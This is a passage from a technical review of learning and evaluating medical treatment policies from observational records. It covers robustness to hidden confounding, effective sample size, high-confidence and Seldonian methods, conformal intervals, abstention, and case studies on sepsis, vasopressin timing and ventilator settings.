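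Kallus and Zhou measure "regret" against the baseline rather than the best available policy, so their method is a version of the worst-case-gain rule. Because the baseline has zero regret against itself, the algorithm can always return it when no other policy is sure to do better. Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

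If hospital A does not yet use the second drug routinely, an ordinary algorithm recommends it for everyone. The robust method rejects it at any Γ above about 1.22, well below the true value of 4, and so avoids a 10-point loss in survival. But if doctors at another hospital had chosen by coin toss and seen the same survival rates, 64% and 56%, the 8-point gain would be real, and the same method with the same Γ would still reject the drug. Since the records are identical, no algorithm could tell the two hospitals apart.

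The method's recommendation also depends on the choice of baseline. With a Γ of 1.5, it keeps the first drug if that drug is already standard care, but otherwise does not introduce it.

### From hormone records to the hormone trial

Kallus and Zhou trained policies on the records of 48,458 women in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative and tested them on 13,594 women in its trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, where lower is better. They subtracted a fixed bonus from the score of each treated woman to represent other benefits of hormones, such as relief from menopausal symptoms. The size of these benefits on this scale is unknown, so they tried bonuses from 0.50 to 1.50. They used treating nobody as the baseline.

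The table gives each policy's estimated loss in the trial compared with the baseline. Negative numbers are gains.

| Bonus | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.11 | Γ = 1.20 | Γ = 1.28 | Γ = 7.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.62 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| 1.43 | −0.18 | −0.22 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 1.50 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

With a bonus of 0.57, returning to the baseline of treating nobody avoided a loss of 0.59. With a bonus of 0.86, the policy learned with a moderate Γ beat the baseline by 0.62, but this gain was lost at a Γ of 7.39. With the largest bonus, most of the caution was unnecessary because a policy learned with little caution already beat the baseline. In the middle range of bonuses, the robust policies mostly treated younger women, which fits later evidence that hormones help them more.

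The third row is unfavorable to the method, because its policy did worse than the baseline at a Γ of 1.28. The real confounding may have been stronger than that, the women in the trial may have differed from those in the records, or the result may have been due to chance. The results table has no standard errors, but if blood pressure enters the calculation at its usual level of about 130, the standard error for a policy that treats a tenth of the women would be about 0.7, which is larger than any number in the table above.

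*Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) used the same study to estimate the effect of hormones on blood pressure at each age. At a Γ of only 1.22, the range of possible effects included zero for nearly all the women.

### Tests with planted confounding

In the conference version of the paper, Zhou and Kallus created hidden confounding in data from a stroke trial. They compared aspirin plus high-dose heparin with aspirin alone in 7,233 patients. From the training data, they removed the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best, which made heparin look better than it was. In the full trial, heparin was harmful on average.

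At small values of Γ, the robust policies did about as well as the ordinary one, and they improved as Γ rose. When Γ was between about 1.35 and 1.65, they assigned heparin to 1% to 20% of patients, generally those at higher risk of death. Above about 2.5, they assigned it to almost nobody. Withholding heparin avoided a harm for most patients. It may have denied a benefit to those at highest risk, but a review of earlier trials had found too little evidence to tell whether heparin helped such patients.

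The downside of caution is easier to see in a simulation by Kallus and Zhou, who knew every patient's outcome under both options. Policies from ordinary methods did worse than treating nobody. The robust policies did better than treating nobody at moderate values of Γ, but at very large values they treated almost nobody and the gain vanished.

In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) argue that the method returns to its baseline too quickly. They derive bounds on a policy's value that are as narrow as the sensitivity model allows, and estimate them with a correction similar to the doubly robust one. The baseline in their simulation assigned treatment at random. The table gives each policy's average gain over that baseline across ten runs, with both robust methods using the true Γ.

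| True Γ | Ordinary doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The ordinary method did best when confounding was mild. When confounding was strong, the new method kept several times as much of the gain as Kallus and Zhou's method.

Part of this lead probably comes from a different decision rule. Hess and colleagues use maximin, which they describe as equivalent to minimising the largest loss against a baseline, but the two rules can disagree. For hospital A's second drug, maximin compares the lowest possible survival with and without the drug. That figure is higher with the drug at every Γ, so maximin would always adopt this harmful drug, while Kallus and Zhou's rule would reject it.

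Hess and colleagues also tested their method on data from the stroke trial, using all four of its treatments and a different kind of planted confounding. Their policy did best at a Γ of 24. By a rough calculation, removing patients to create the confounding changed the odds of treatment by a factor of only about two. The Γ that gives the best policy therefore need not match the strength of the confounding.

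### Volunteers who differ from other patients

Random assignment removes hidden confounding within a trial, but the people who join may differ from other patients in unrecorded ways. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, mention antidepressant trials, which depend on volunteers. Their model, *Γ-biased sampling*, concerns who enters the trial rather than who gets the treatment. Among people with the same recorded features, each person's probability of entering, given how they would respond to each treatment, must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the average. The model doesn't limit how much recorded features can affect entry, because a hospital can adjust for them.

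Suppose 70% of a trial's volunteers recover with a drug and 60% without it. At a Γ of 1.2, recovery among the hospital's own patients could be 64% to 75% with the drug and 52% to 67% without it. The drug's effect could range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of 23. Maximin picks the drug because 64% is more than 52%, and minimax regret picks it because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. The worst-case-gain rule keeps current care, and it would also keep the drug if the drug were current care.

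Lei and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For each kind of patient, the worst-case-gain rule keeps whichever option is already in use if the average effect in the trial falls between a lower and an upper threshold. The gap between the thresholds widens as Γ grows. Keeping current care is reasonable if good evidence supports it, but the rule also keeps a treatment that became standard by habit.

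### When the estimate is low but the policy is good

In *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) ask what would have happened to a particular patient under different treatment. They used a sepsis simulator in which the state consists of four vital signs and the policy can switch three treatments on or off at each step. In the simulator, 20% of patients had diabetes, which affected how their condition changed from step to step, but the algorithm had no data on who had it.

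Lally and colleagues' sensitivity parameter Δ limits how far a hidden feature can change the odds of each next state, not the odds of treatment. To set it, they hid each vital sign in turn, measured how much the transition probabilities changed, and used the largest change for each state and action. The algorithm used recorded courses of treatment in which about half of the decisions were random to search for the policy with the best worst-case result for that patient. They then scored this policy in the full simulator, which included diabetes, with rewards from −10 for death to 10 for discharge.

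| Patients | Estimated improvement over recorded treatment | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Not diabetic | −0.5 | 5.0 |

For patients without diabetes, a review committee that relied on the estimate would have rejected a policy that was 5.0 points better than the recorded treatment. The estimates are low partly because hiding a vital sign changed the probabilities more than hiding diabetes did for these patients. The algorithm also lets the adversary choose separately for each time, state and action, much as rectangular methods do.

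The policies did nearly as well as those the same algorithm found when it knew the true effect of diabetes on the odds. Policies found with that knowledge are the best this cautious approach could achieve, though not necessarily the best possible treatment. The evidence is limited to ten courses of each kind, and their results varied widely. The algorithm also knew the average transition probabilities exactly, which no hospital does.

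### Where a credible Γ could come from

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that policymakers choose the limit based on their prior beliefs about confounding. They cannot determine it from the data, but some kinds of evidence can make the choice less arbitrary.

One way to choose Γ is to drop each recorded feature in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone records, dropping most features changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but age had a larger effect. If doctors believe that no unrecorded reason mattered more than the typical recorded one, a Γ of about 1.2 is defensible. Kallus and Zhou also calculated how each policy would perform if the confounding were stronger or weaker than the policy assumed. They suggest 1.14, because the policy trained with that value stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding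 was weaker. But small differences in Γ can matter. With a bonus of 0.93, the trial results for policies trained just below and just above 1.14 ranged from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.21.

This comparison can fail if the most important reason is missing from the records. A doctor's impression of frailty, for example, draws on many signs at once and may influence treatment more than any single recorded variable.

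Other evidence can show that a proposed Γ is too small. If the records suggest that a drug affects an outcome it cannot affect, Γ must be large enough to explain the false result. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses randomised trials in a similar way to find a lower limit for the strength of confounding, and applies the method to the Women's Health Initiative. If a trial at hospital A showed that the first drug raises survival by 10 points, Γ would have to be at least 1.80. The true value is 4, so a Γ can pass this test and still be too small.

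Zhou and Kallus advise choosing a larger Γ when in doubt. They say that if nothing is known about the hidden reasons, Γ should have no limit, and then we cannot be certain that any change from current care is safe. At hospital A, survival with the second drug could then be anywhere from 32% to 82%. Their advice treats harm from changing treatment as worse than equal harm from leaving it alone, a value judgement that does not come from the sensitivity model.

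A hospital without a credible Γ can still report the value at which its decision would change. That value is 1.22 for the second drug, and doctors may well know whether they favoured sturdy patients by more than that. If they did, or if they cannot say, Steier recommends collecting data that resolve the confounding before trusting the estimate. A randomised trial of the drug with 200 patients in each group would have a standard error of about 5 points, usually small enough to tell a gain of 8 points from a loss of 10.

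## Can measures of uncertainty tell a clinician when to follow a policy?

A trial of the second drug would base its estimate on 400 patients. An estimate from old records also comes with a *confidence interval*, a range that would contain the policy's true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Hospitals have far more records than a trial has patients, but when a policy covers a series of decisions, few patients match it at every step, so the interval is often very wide.

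### How many patients are behind an estimate?

The *effective sample size* (ESS) is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. If $w_i$ is the importance weight of patient $i$, then

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The five invented patients at hospital A have weights of 2, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so their ESS is 25/8.5, or 2.9. If patient 1 had a weight of 20, the ESS would be 1.3, because his outcome would dominate the estimate.

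The effective sample size (ESS) shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose 3,855 patients each go through 13 decisions. If doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time at each decision, about 980 patients will receive treatment that matches the policy throughout. At 70% agreement, about 37 will, and at 50%, probably none.

The sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, with an average of 13 decisions each. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even a policy of always taking the doctors' most common action matched only 167. If 20 of those 25 had survived, the 95% interval for the survival rate would run from about 64% to 96%. About 79% of patients survived under their doctors' care, so the learned policy might lead to anything from 15 more deaths per hundred patients to 17 fewer.

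The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 decisions, because a short stay is easier to match than a long one. With enough data, large weights on the few long stays that match would correct for this, but a sample of 25 contains hardly any of them. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. That calculation included only patients who had received neither, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

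Some evaluations have almost no usable patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one policy learned by a neural network had an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.0 out of 500 because a single patient carried nearly all the weight. The confidence interval can then be misleadingly narrow, because the usual standard error for a weighted average depends on how far outcomes lie from the estimate, and here the estimate is almost equal to that one patient's outcome. Analysts should therefore report the ESS next to the interval.

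*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients. That is 0.21%, far below the 10% minimum it cites as a common rule of thumb. Its purely model-based and doubly robust estimates differed by 0.055, more than the tolerance of 0.02, but by only 0.007 after the analysts adjusted the outcome measure for confounding. Such agreement is reassuring, but both estimates come from the same records and can share an error.

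Some researchers avoid weights by plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given, and take lowest mortality at a gap of zero as a sign that the policy is right. Gottesman and colleagues found this U-shaped pattern even for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will produce it.

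Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate policies that stay close to what doctors already do. They also suggest policies that give several actions some probability, because more records then contribute to the estimate. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build intervals from both real and synthetic data. Synthetic patients can narrow an interval, but they add evidence only to the extent that their simulator is accurate.

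### Returning no policy at all

A hospital can use the lower end of the interval to test whether a policy is good enough to follow. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to calculate a lower bound on a policy's value from records made under other policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, uses such bounds to choose policies. The user sets a minimum value and an error rate, such as 5%, and the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum with at most that probability.

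Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extend this to any harm that the user can measure. They call their algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. If $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns and $g$ measures how much more harm that policy does than current care, the algorithm must satisfy

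$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here δ is the permitted error rate, not a radius. A typical algorithm splits the records in two. It uses one part to pick a candidate policy that is likely to pass a safety test, and the other to run the test, which calculates an upper bound on the candidate's extra harm compared with the current policy. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its current policy. Using separate records prevents the choice of candidate from biasing the test.

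The error rate limits how often a harmful policy passes, but not how often a good one fails. Suppose hospital A's new policy truly adds 1.6 days at home, and the estimated gain has an SD of 8 days per effective patient. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero.

| Effective sample size | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusing the good policy | 74% | 36% | 1% |
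| Chance of accepting a policy with no benefit | 5% | 5% | 5% |

This test assumes that the average estimate is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality, a stricter bound, needs only the range of possible values, but importance weights make that range very wide. If outcomes can be up to 30 days and weights up to 20, a weighted outcome can be as high as 600 days, and getting within 1.6 days of the true average would take about 210,000 records. Thomas and colleagues had the same problem in an artificial hiring example, where the algorithm had to predict applicants' ability without favouring one group. It needed about 500,000 records to return a solution more than half the time with the strict bound, but only about 1,500 with Student's t-test. They call the t-test version *quasi-Seldonian* because its guarantee is only approximate.

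They tried a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Before each meal, the patient injects

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

The doctor sets a range for each of the two personal constants, $CF$ and $CR$, and the patient uses a new random pair from these ranges every day. The algorithm then searches 27 narrower ranges for a better one. It may switch only if there is 95% confidence that low blood sugar, the more dangerous error, will not become more common. Thomas and colleagues compared it with a similar algorithm that lacked this condition and always switched to the range with the best estimate.

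In 200 trials with one simulated adult, the cautious algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after a month, frequently after 100 to 150 days, and almost always after about 180. It never made low blood sugar more common. The unrestricted algorithm often did when it had little data, but after about 75 days it was safe in at least 95% of trials. The guarantee therefore delayed useful changes by roughly one to two and a half months. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, reports safe improvements with one to five months of data in the 2019 version of the experiment.

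An error rate of 5% would have allowed up to ten harmful changes in 200 trials, so the test was probably stricter than necessary. One reason is that the algorithm divides the 5% among 28 separate bounds, which raises each margin from about 1.6 standard errors to 2.9.

The problem also suited the method. Each narrower range covers a quarter of the original one, so about 45 of 180 days count directly towards its estimate. The proportion is far smaller for any intensive-care policy with 13 decisions per patient. The guarantee holds only while the patient's future days resemble the recorded ones.

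### An interval for one patient's outcome

A clinician may care more about the patient in front of her than about a policy's average outcome. *Conformal prediction* can use any prediction model to give a range for one patient's outcome. Suppose hospital A has a model that predicts days at home, and its statisticians calculate the size of the model's error for each of 99 patients who were not in the training data. If the 90th smallest error is 12 days, the 90% interval for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus 12 days.

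This works because the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, though the interval will then be wide. But the patients must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one.

The promised coverage is an average over patients. At hospital A, where two in five patients are severe, the intervals might contain the outcome for 98% of mild patients and 78% of severe ones, which averages 90%. At hospital B, where four in five are severe, the same intervals would contain the outcome for 82% of patients, even if mild and severe patients respond as they did at hospital A. Statisticians can correct for this by counting each severe patient in the calibration group twice and each mild one a third of a time, to match hospital B's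 mix. This reweighting does not correct for changes in how mild or severe patients respond.

The same mismatch arises inside hospital A if the interval is for the outcome *with the drug*. The clinicians gave the drug to half of the severe patients and a third of the mild ones, so half of the treated patients are severe, compared with 40% of all patients. An interval calibrated on treated patients therefore needs reweighting before it can be used for the rest, and it also requires assuming that there is no hidden confounding.

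These intervals include the ordinary variation between patients. Suppose severe patients average 16 days at home with the drug and 8 without it, and outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 days. The 90% intervals are about 3 to 29 days with the drug and 0 to 21 days without it. They overlap heavily, even if the hospital knows the average gain of 8 days almost exactly. A clinician who followed the policy only when the intervals did not overlap would withhold a very effective drug.

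### Which attitude to risk do prediction sets suit?

When the unknown is a category, such as a diagnosis, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that these sets suit a decision maker who wants to maximise *value at risk*, the result that a decision will reach or exceed with a chosen probability, such as 98%. Such a person should again use maximin, this time within the set, by choosing the action whose worst result across those diagnoses is best. Someone who wants the highest average result is better served by accurate probabilities.

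They tested this on chest X-rays, with the following scores for each action:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Covid-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of being normal and a 5% chance of having pneumonia. Doing nothing scores 9.5 on average, while ordering more tests scores only 4.15. But a clinician can be 98% sure of scoring at least 4 by testing, and only at least 0 by doing nothing. A clinician who wants 98% certainty therefore orders tests, while one who accepts 90% certainty, or who maximises the average score, does nothing. The clinician who maximises the average would do nothing until the chance of pneumonia reached 44%.

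Standard conformal sets are designed to be small, which doesn't necessarily help with the decision. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm first finds the action with the best guaranteed score, then builds the set from every diagnosis for which that action scores at least that well. It uses held-out patients to make sure the sets contain the true diagnosis often enough.

On the X-rays, choosing the action with the highest average score meant doing nothing for more than 60% of Covid-19 patients. The risk-averse algorithm, set to 98%, cut this to below 10% and lost less than 5% of the average score. In a second test, on film recommendations, the algorithm cut bad recommendations by 75% and lost 15% of the average score. The researchers divided each dataset at random, so neither test involved a distribution shift. Actions are also easier to score in diagnosis than in treatment choice. A patient's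 diagnosis is the same whatever the doctor does, so one label is enough to score every action, while a treatment record shows the outcome of only the treatment given.

Value at risk is an odd standard for many treatment decisions. At the 98% level, it ignores a 1% risk of death, and it would also ignore a 1% chance of a cure. The guarantee also holds only on average over patients, and the algorithm gives less protection to patients for whom a guarantee means giving up more benefit. Kiyani and colleagues describe a version that enforces the guarantee separately within chosen groups, which seems necessary if those patients are the ones the hospital is worried about.

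### Abstaining where good policies disagree

All of these methods make a recommendation for every patient unless they reject the policy altogether. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows a policy to treat, not treat or *abstain*, which leaves the decision to someone else. The reward for abstaining is the average of the patient's two potential outcomes, which is the expected outcome of deciding by coin toss, plus a small bonus $p$.

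The algorithm splits the records in half. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value and keeps every other policy whose estimate is close to it. The permitted gap is wider for policies that differ from the best one more often, because chance affects those comparisons more. The algorithm then changes each kept policy so that the policy abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one. On the second half, it picks the changed policy with the highest value, counting the bonus.

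For example, suppose the best policy gives a drug to patients whose oxygen level is below 93%, and policies with cut-offs of 92% and 94% do almost as well. All three treat a patient at 88% and leave a patient at 97% untreated. They disagree only about patients between 92% and 94%, so the algorithm may abstain for those patients.

Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall against the best policy that never abstains is at most

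$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of records, $d$ measures how complex the policies are and κ is the smallest probability with which clinicians chose either option. This shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the usual $1/\sqrt n$. As under Mandal's margin condition, patients with effects close to zero no longer slow the learning, here because the policy can abstain for them. If the effect is smaller than $2p$, abstaining earns more than even the correct treatment does.

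So the fast rate depends on there being a bonus. With $p$ set to zero, the guarantee returns to $1/\sqrt n$. At hospital A, half of the severe patients get the drug under current care. If the clinicians' choices among them are unrelated to who benefits, returning these patients to the clinicians gives the same average outcome as deciding by coin toss, and the bonus is zero.

Abstaining also gives some protection against a change in how patients respond. Sawarni and colleagues consider all settings within a Wasserstein distance of α from the records, measured here by the average absolute change in outcomes. They prove that

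$$\min_{P}V(\pi)=V^{(\alpha/2)}(\pi)-\alpha$$

where $V^{(\alpha/2)}$ is the policy's value with a bonus of α/2. If the policy commits to a treatment, an adversary can spend the whole distance on that treatment's outcome and lower the result by α. If a coin decides, each outcome counts for only half, so the same distance lowers the result by only α/2. The policy that maximises the worst case is therefore the one that maximises ordinary value with a bonus of α/2 for abstaining.

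With an α of 2 days, the bonus is 1 day, and the robust policy abstains for any kind of patient whose average gain is less than 2 days. Severe patients at hospital A gain 8 days and still get the drug. A patient who would gain 1.5 days gets the coin toss instead and loses 0.75 days on average if nothing has shifted. The theorem justifies choosing at random but not referring the patient to a doctor, who could do better or worse than the coin under the same shift.

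Disagreement between policies is a useful warning of thin data. When Gottesman and colleagues re-ran one sepsis algorithm with different random starting points for grouping the patients, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A rule that abstained wherever two such policies differed would give no recommendation for about three-quarters of decisions. But disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the policies share, such as one caused by the hidden confounding that makes hospital A's second drug look helpful. Sawarni and colleagues assume there is no hidden confounding.

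### Refusing the whole policy or only part of it

A safety test that covers all patients can reject a policy because of patients for whom it makes little difference. Suppose a new policy changes everyone's treatment, adding 2 days at home for a quarter of patients and nothing for the rest, an average gain of 0.5 days. The estimated gain for each patient whose treatment changes has an SD of 16 days. In a test on 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.5 days, and the policy fails 74% of the time. If the policy instead abstains for the three-quarters who don't benefit, the average gain is still 0.5 days, but those patients add no noise because they stay on current care. The standard error falls to about 0.25 days and the chance of failure to about 37%.

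Sawarni and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It learns policies that can abstain, using abstention bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, in that order, and gives the baseline treatment wherever a policy abstains. It tests each resulting policy on separate records and returns the first whose gain over the baseline has a lower bound above zero. The five tests share the 5% error rate.

More than 2,000 simulated runs compared the new algorithm with high-confidence policy improvement and with a method that tests only the best-looking policy. The new algorithm returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs. With 1,000 records or more, it found an improvement more often than the other two methods, and the policies it accepted produced larger gains. With 500 or fewer, testing only the best-looking policy worked better, perhaps because the new algorithm divides its allowed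 error rate among five tests, which makes each one harder to pass. All the data were artificial, with one decision per patient and known treatment probabilities, so the algorithm's advantage may be smaller with hospital records.

### What happens to the patients who are passed on?

Abstention can make a policy look safer by leaving the hard cases to clinicians. Whether patients benefit depends on how well clinicians treat those cases, which their usual results predict poorly. In this invented example, 30% of patients are hard cases, and the table shows the share of patients who get the right treatment.

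| Who decides | Clear cases | Hard cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 95% | 65% | 86% |
| Clinicians alone | 96% | 60% | 85% |
| Policy, with hard cases passed to clinicians | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |

A review committee that assumed clinicians get their usual 85% of hard cases right would expect the combination of policy and clinicians to reach 92%. The combination actually does slightly worse than either would alone. If clinicians got 75% of the hard cases right, perhaps because they could see signs that are not in the records, the combination would reach 89%.

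Sawarni and colleagues' simulations do not settle this, because they give every deferred patient a fixed baseline treatment. The researchers mention earlier work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in which an expert answers when the algorithm abstains, but note that it offers no guarantee on the result. In the X-ray experiment, more testing works much like a referral, but the researchers assigned its scores in advance rather than measuring patients' outcomes after the tests.

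Gottesman and colleagues suggest that a policy could list possible treatments with a level of confidence in each and leave the choice to the doctor. Off-policy evaluation would then estimate the value of choosing among them with the policy's own probabilities, but doctors don't choose that way. To learn the value of the decisions doctors make with the policy's help, a hospital has to observe them. For example, it could introduce the policy on randomly selected wards and compare the outcomes of all patients there, including those for whom the policy abstained, with outcomes on the other wards.

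## What has happened when learned treatment policies were tested on new patients?

Hospitals have rarely let a learned policy influence treatment and then recorded what happened to the patients. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested a policy in a *prospective* trial, which follows patients from the time the policy comes into use. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records. In most of this work, "new patients" means patients whose records the algorithm did not learn from. Their doctors treated them without seeing the policy's advice, and researchers estimated what would have happened if the doctors had followed it.

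### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records how to dose intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The AI Clinician used the same four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations as the sepsis policies of Gottesman and colleagues. Komorowski and colleagues grouped patients with similar measurements and based the reward on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. They then estimated the policy's value with importance weighting.

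In the same year, Gottesman and colleagues showed that such an estimate can depend on very few patients. Luo and colleagues later ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data prepared in nearly the same way, with different rewards and evaluation methods. In some of them, a policy that chose doses at random scored higher than the learned ones. Random dosing is surely not better for patients, so a high score by these methods is weak evidence that a policy is good. Luo and colleagues also found that many studies had left out such simple comparisons, which would have exposed the problem.

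### A rule for starting vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision, when to add a second drug for septic shock. Doctors treat this condition, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if the pressure stays too low, but no randomised trial has established when to start it. The algorithm chose every hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock.

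The algorithm learned its rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The researchers then compared the rule with how clinicians had treated 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
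| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

When clinicians' hourly choices matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower than when they did not (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were about half as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same. Importance weighting also favoured the rule at the other hospitals. Among 628 Californian patients held out of training, the estimated advantage was 15 points on the reward scale, but its interval ran from −48 to 129.

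None of these patients received vasopressin because of the rule. Clinicians gave the drug at some point to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour in only 338. The hourly comparison also counts hours when the rule did not recommend the drug and clinicians did not give it, so the odds ratio does not measure the effect of starting vasopressin early. Zhao treats a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of the policy remains untested, and by that standard a rule that would nearly triple vasopressin use is largely untested.

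Hidden confounding could explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value* of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded feature could account for the whole association only if it made care that matched the rule at least 1.46 times as likely and death less likely by at least the same factor. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would raise the upper end of the interval from 0.91 to 1. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, and both could plausibly have effects of that size.

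The association also weakened when the researchers changed their settings. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. When they gave later rewards somewhat less weight, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. None of these changes reversed the result, but programmers choose the length of a step, and a large real benefit should not depend much on that choice.

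The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials tested the drug rather than this rule for timing it. Kalimouttou and colleagues point out that patients with less severe shock seemed to do better on vasopressin in one of the trials, which would fit a benefit from earlier treatment, although the difference between the subgroups could easily be due to chance. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that the algorithm makes these decisions better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic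 shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in clinical settings.

### Why agreement with a policy is not a benefit

VentPilot, described in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. It learned from recorded stays and from the preferences of intensive-care doctors. Its developers, from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two American universities, built it using data from 3,002 patients and tested it on the records of 283 other patients in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, discusses the results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

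The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the days a patient is alive and breathing without a machine. In an analysis weighted to make the groups comparable, patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more of these days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

Such a gap can arise even when the advice helps nobody. Suppose 100 stable patients will each have 22 ventilator-free days and 100 unstable patients will each have 12, whatever settings are used. Stable patients need only routine settings, which the policy tends to recommend, so care resembles the advice for 75 of the stable patients but only 25 of the unstable ones.

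| | Stable patients | Unstable patients | Average ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care resembles the advice | 75 | 25 | 19.5 |
| Care differs from the advice | 25 | 75 | 14.5 |

The difference is 5.0 days. It would have been 3.0 days if care had resembled the advice for 65 stable patients and 35 unstable ones. Weighting removes such a gap only if the records show which patients were stable, and they may not capture well how hard a patient is struggling to breathe.

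The Mayo result makes it less likely that the association was peculiar to one hospital or due to chance. It does much less to rule out confounding, because patients who are easy to manage in Seoul are probably easy to manage in Minnesota too. VentPilot's developers also used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. This method also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but it relies on the same records, and its estimate is in units of reward, not days.

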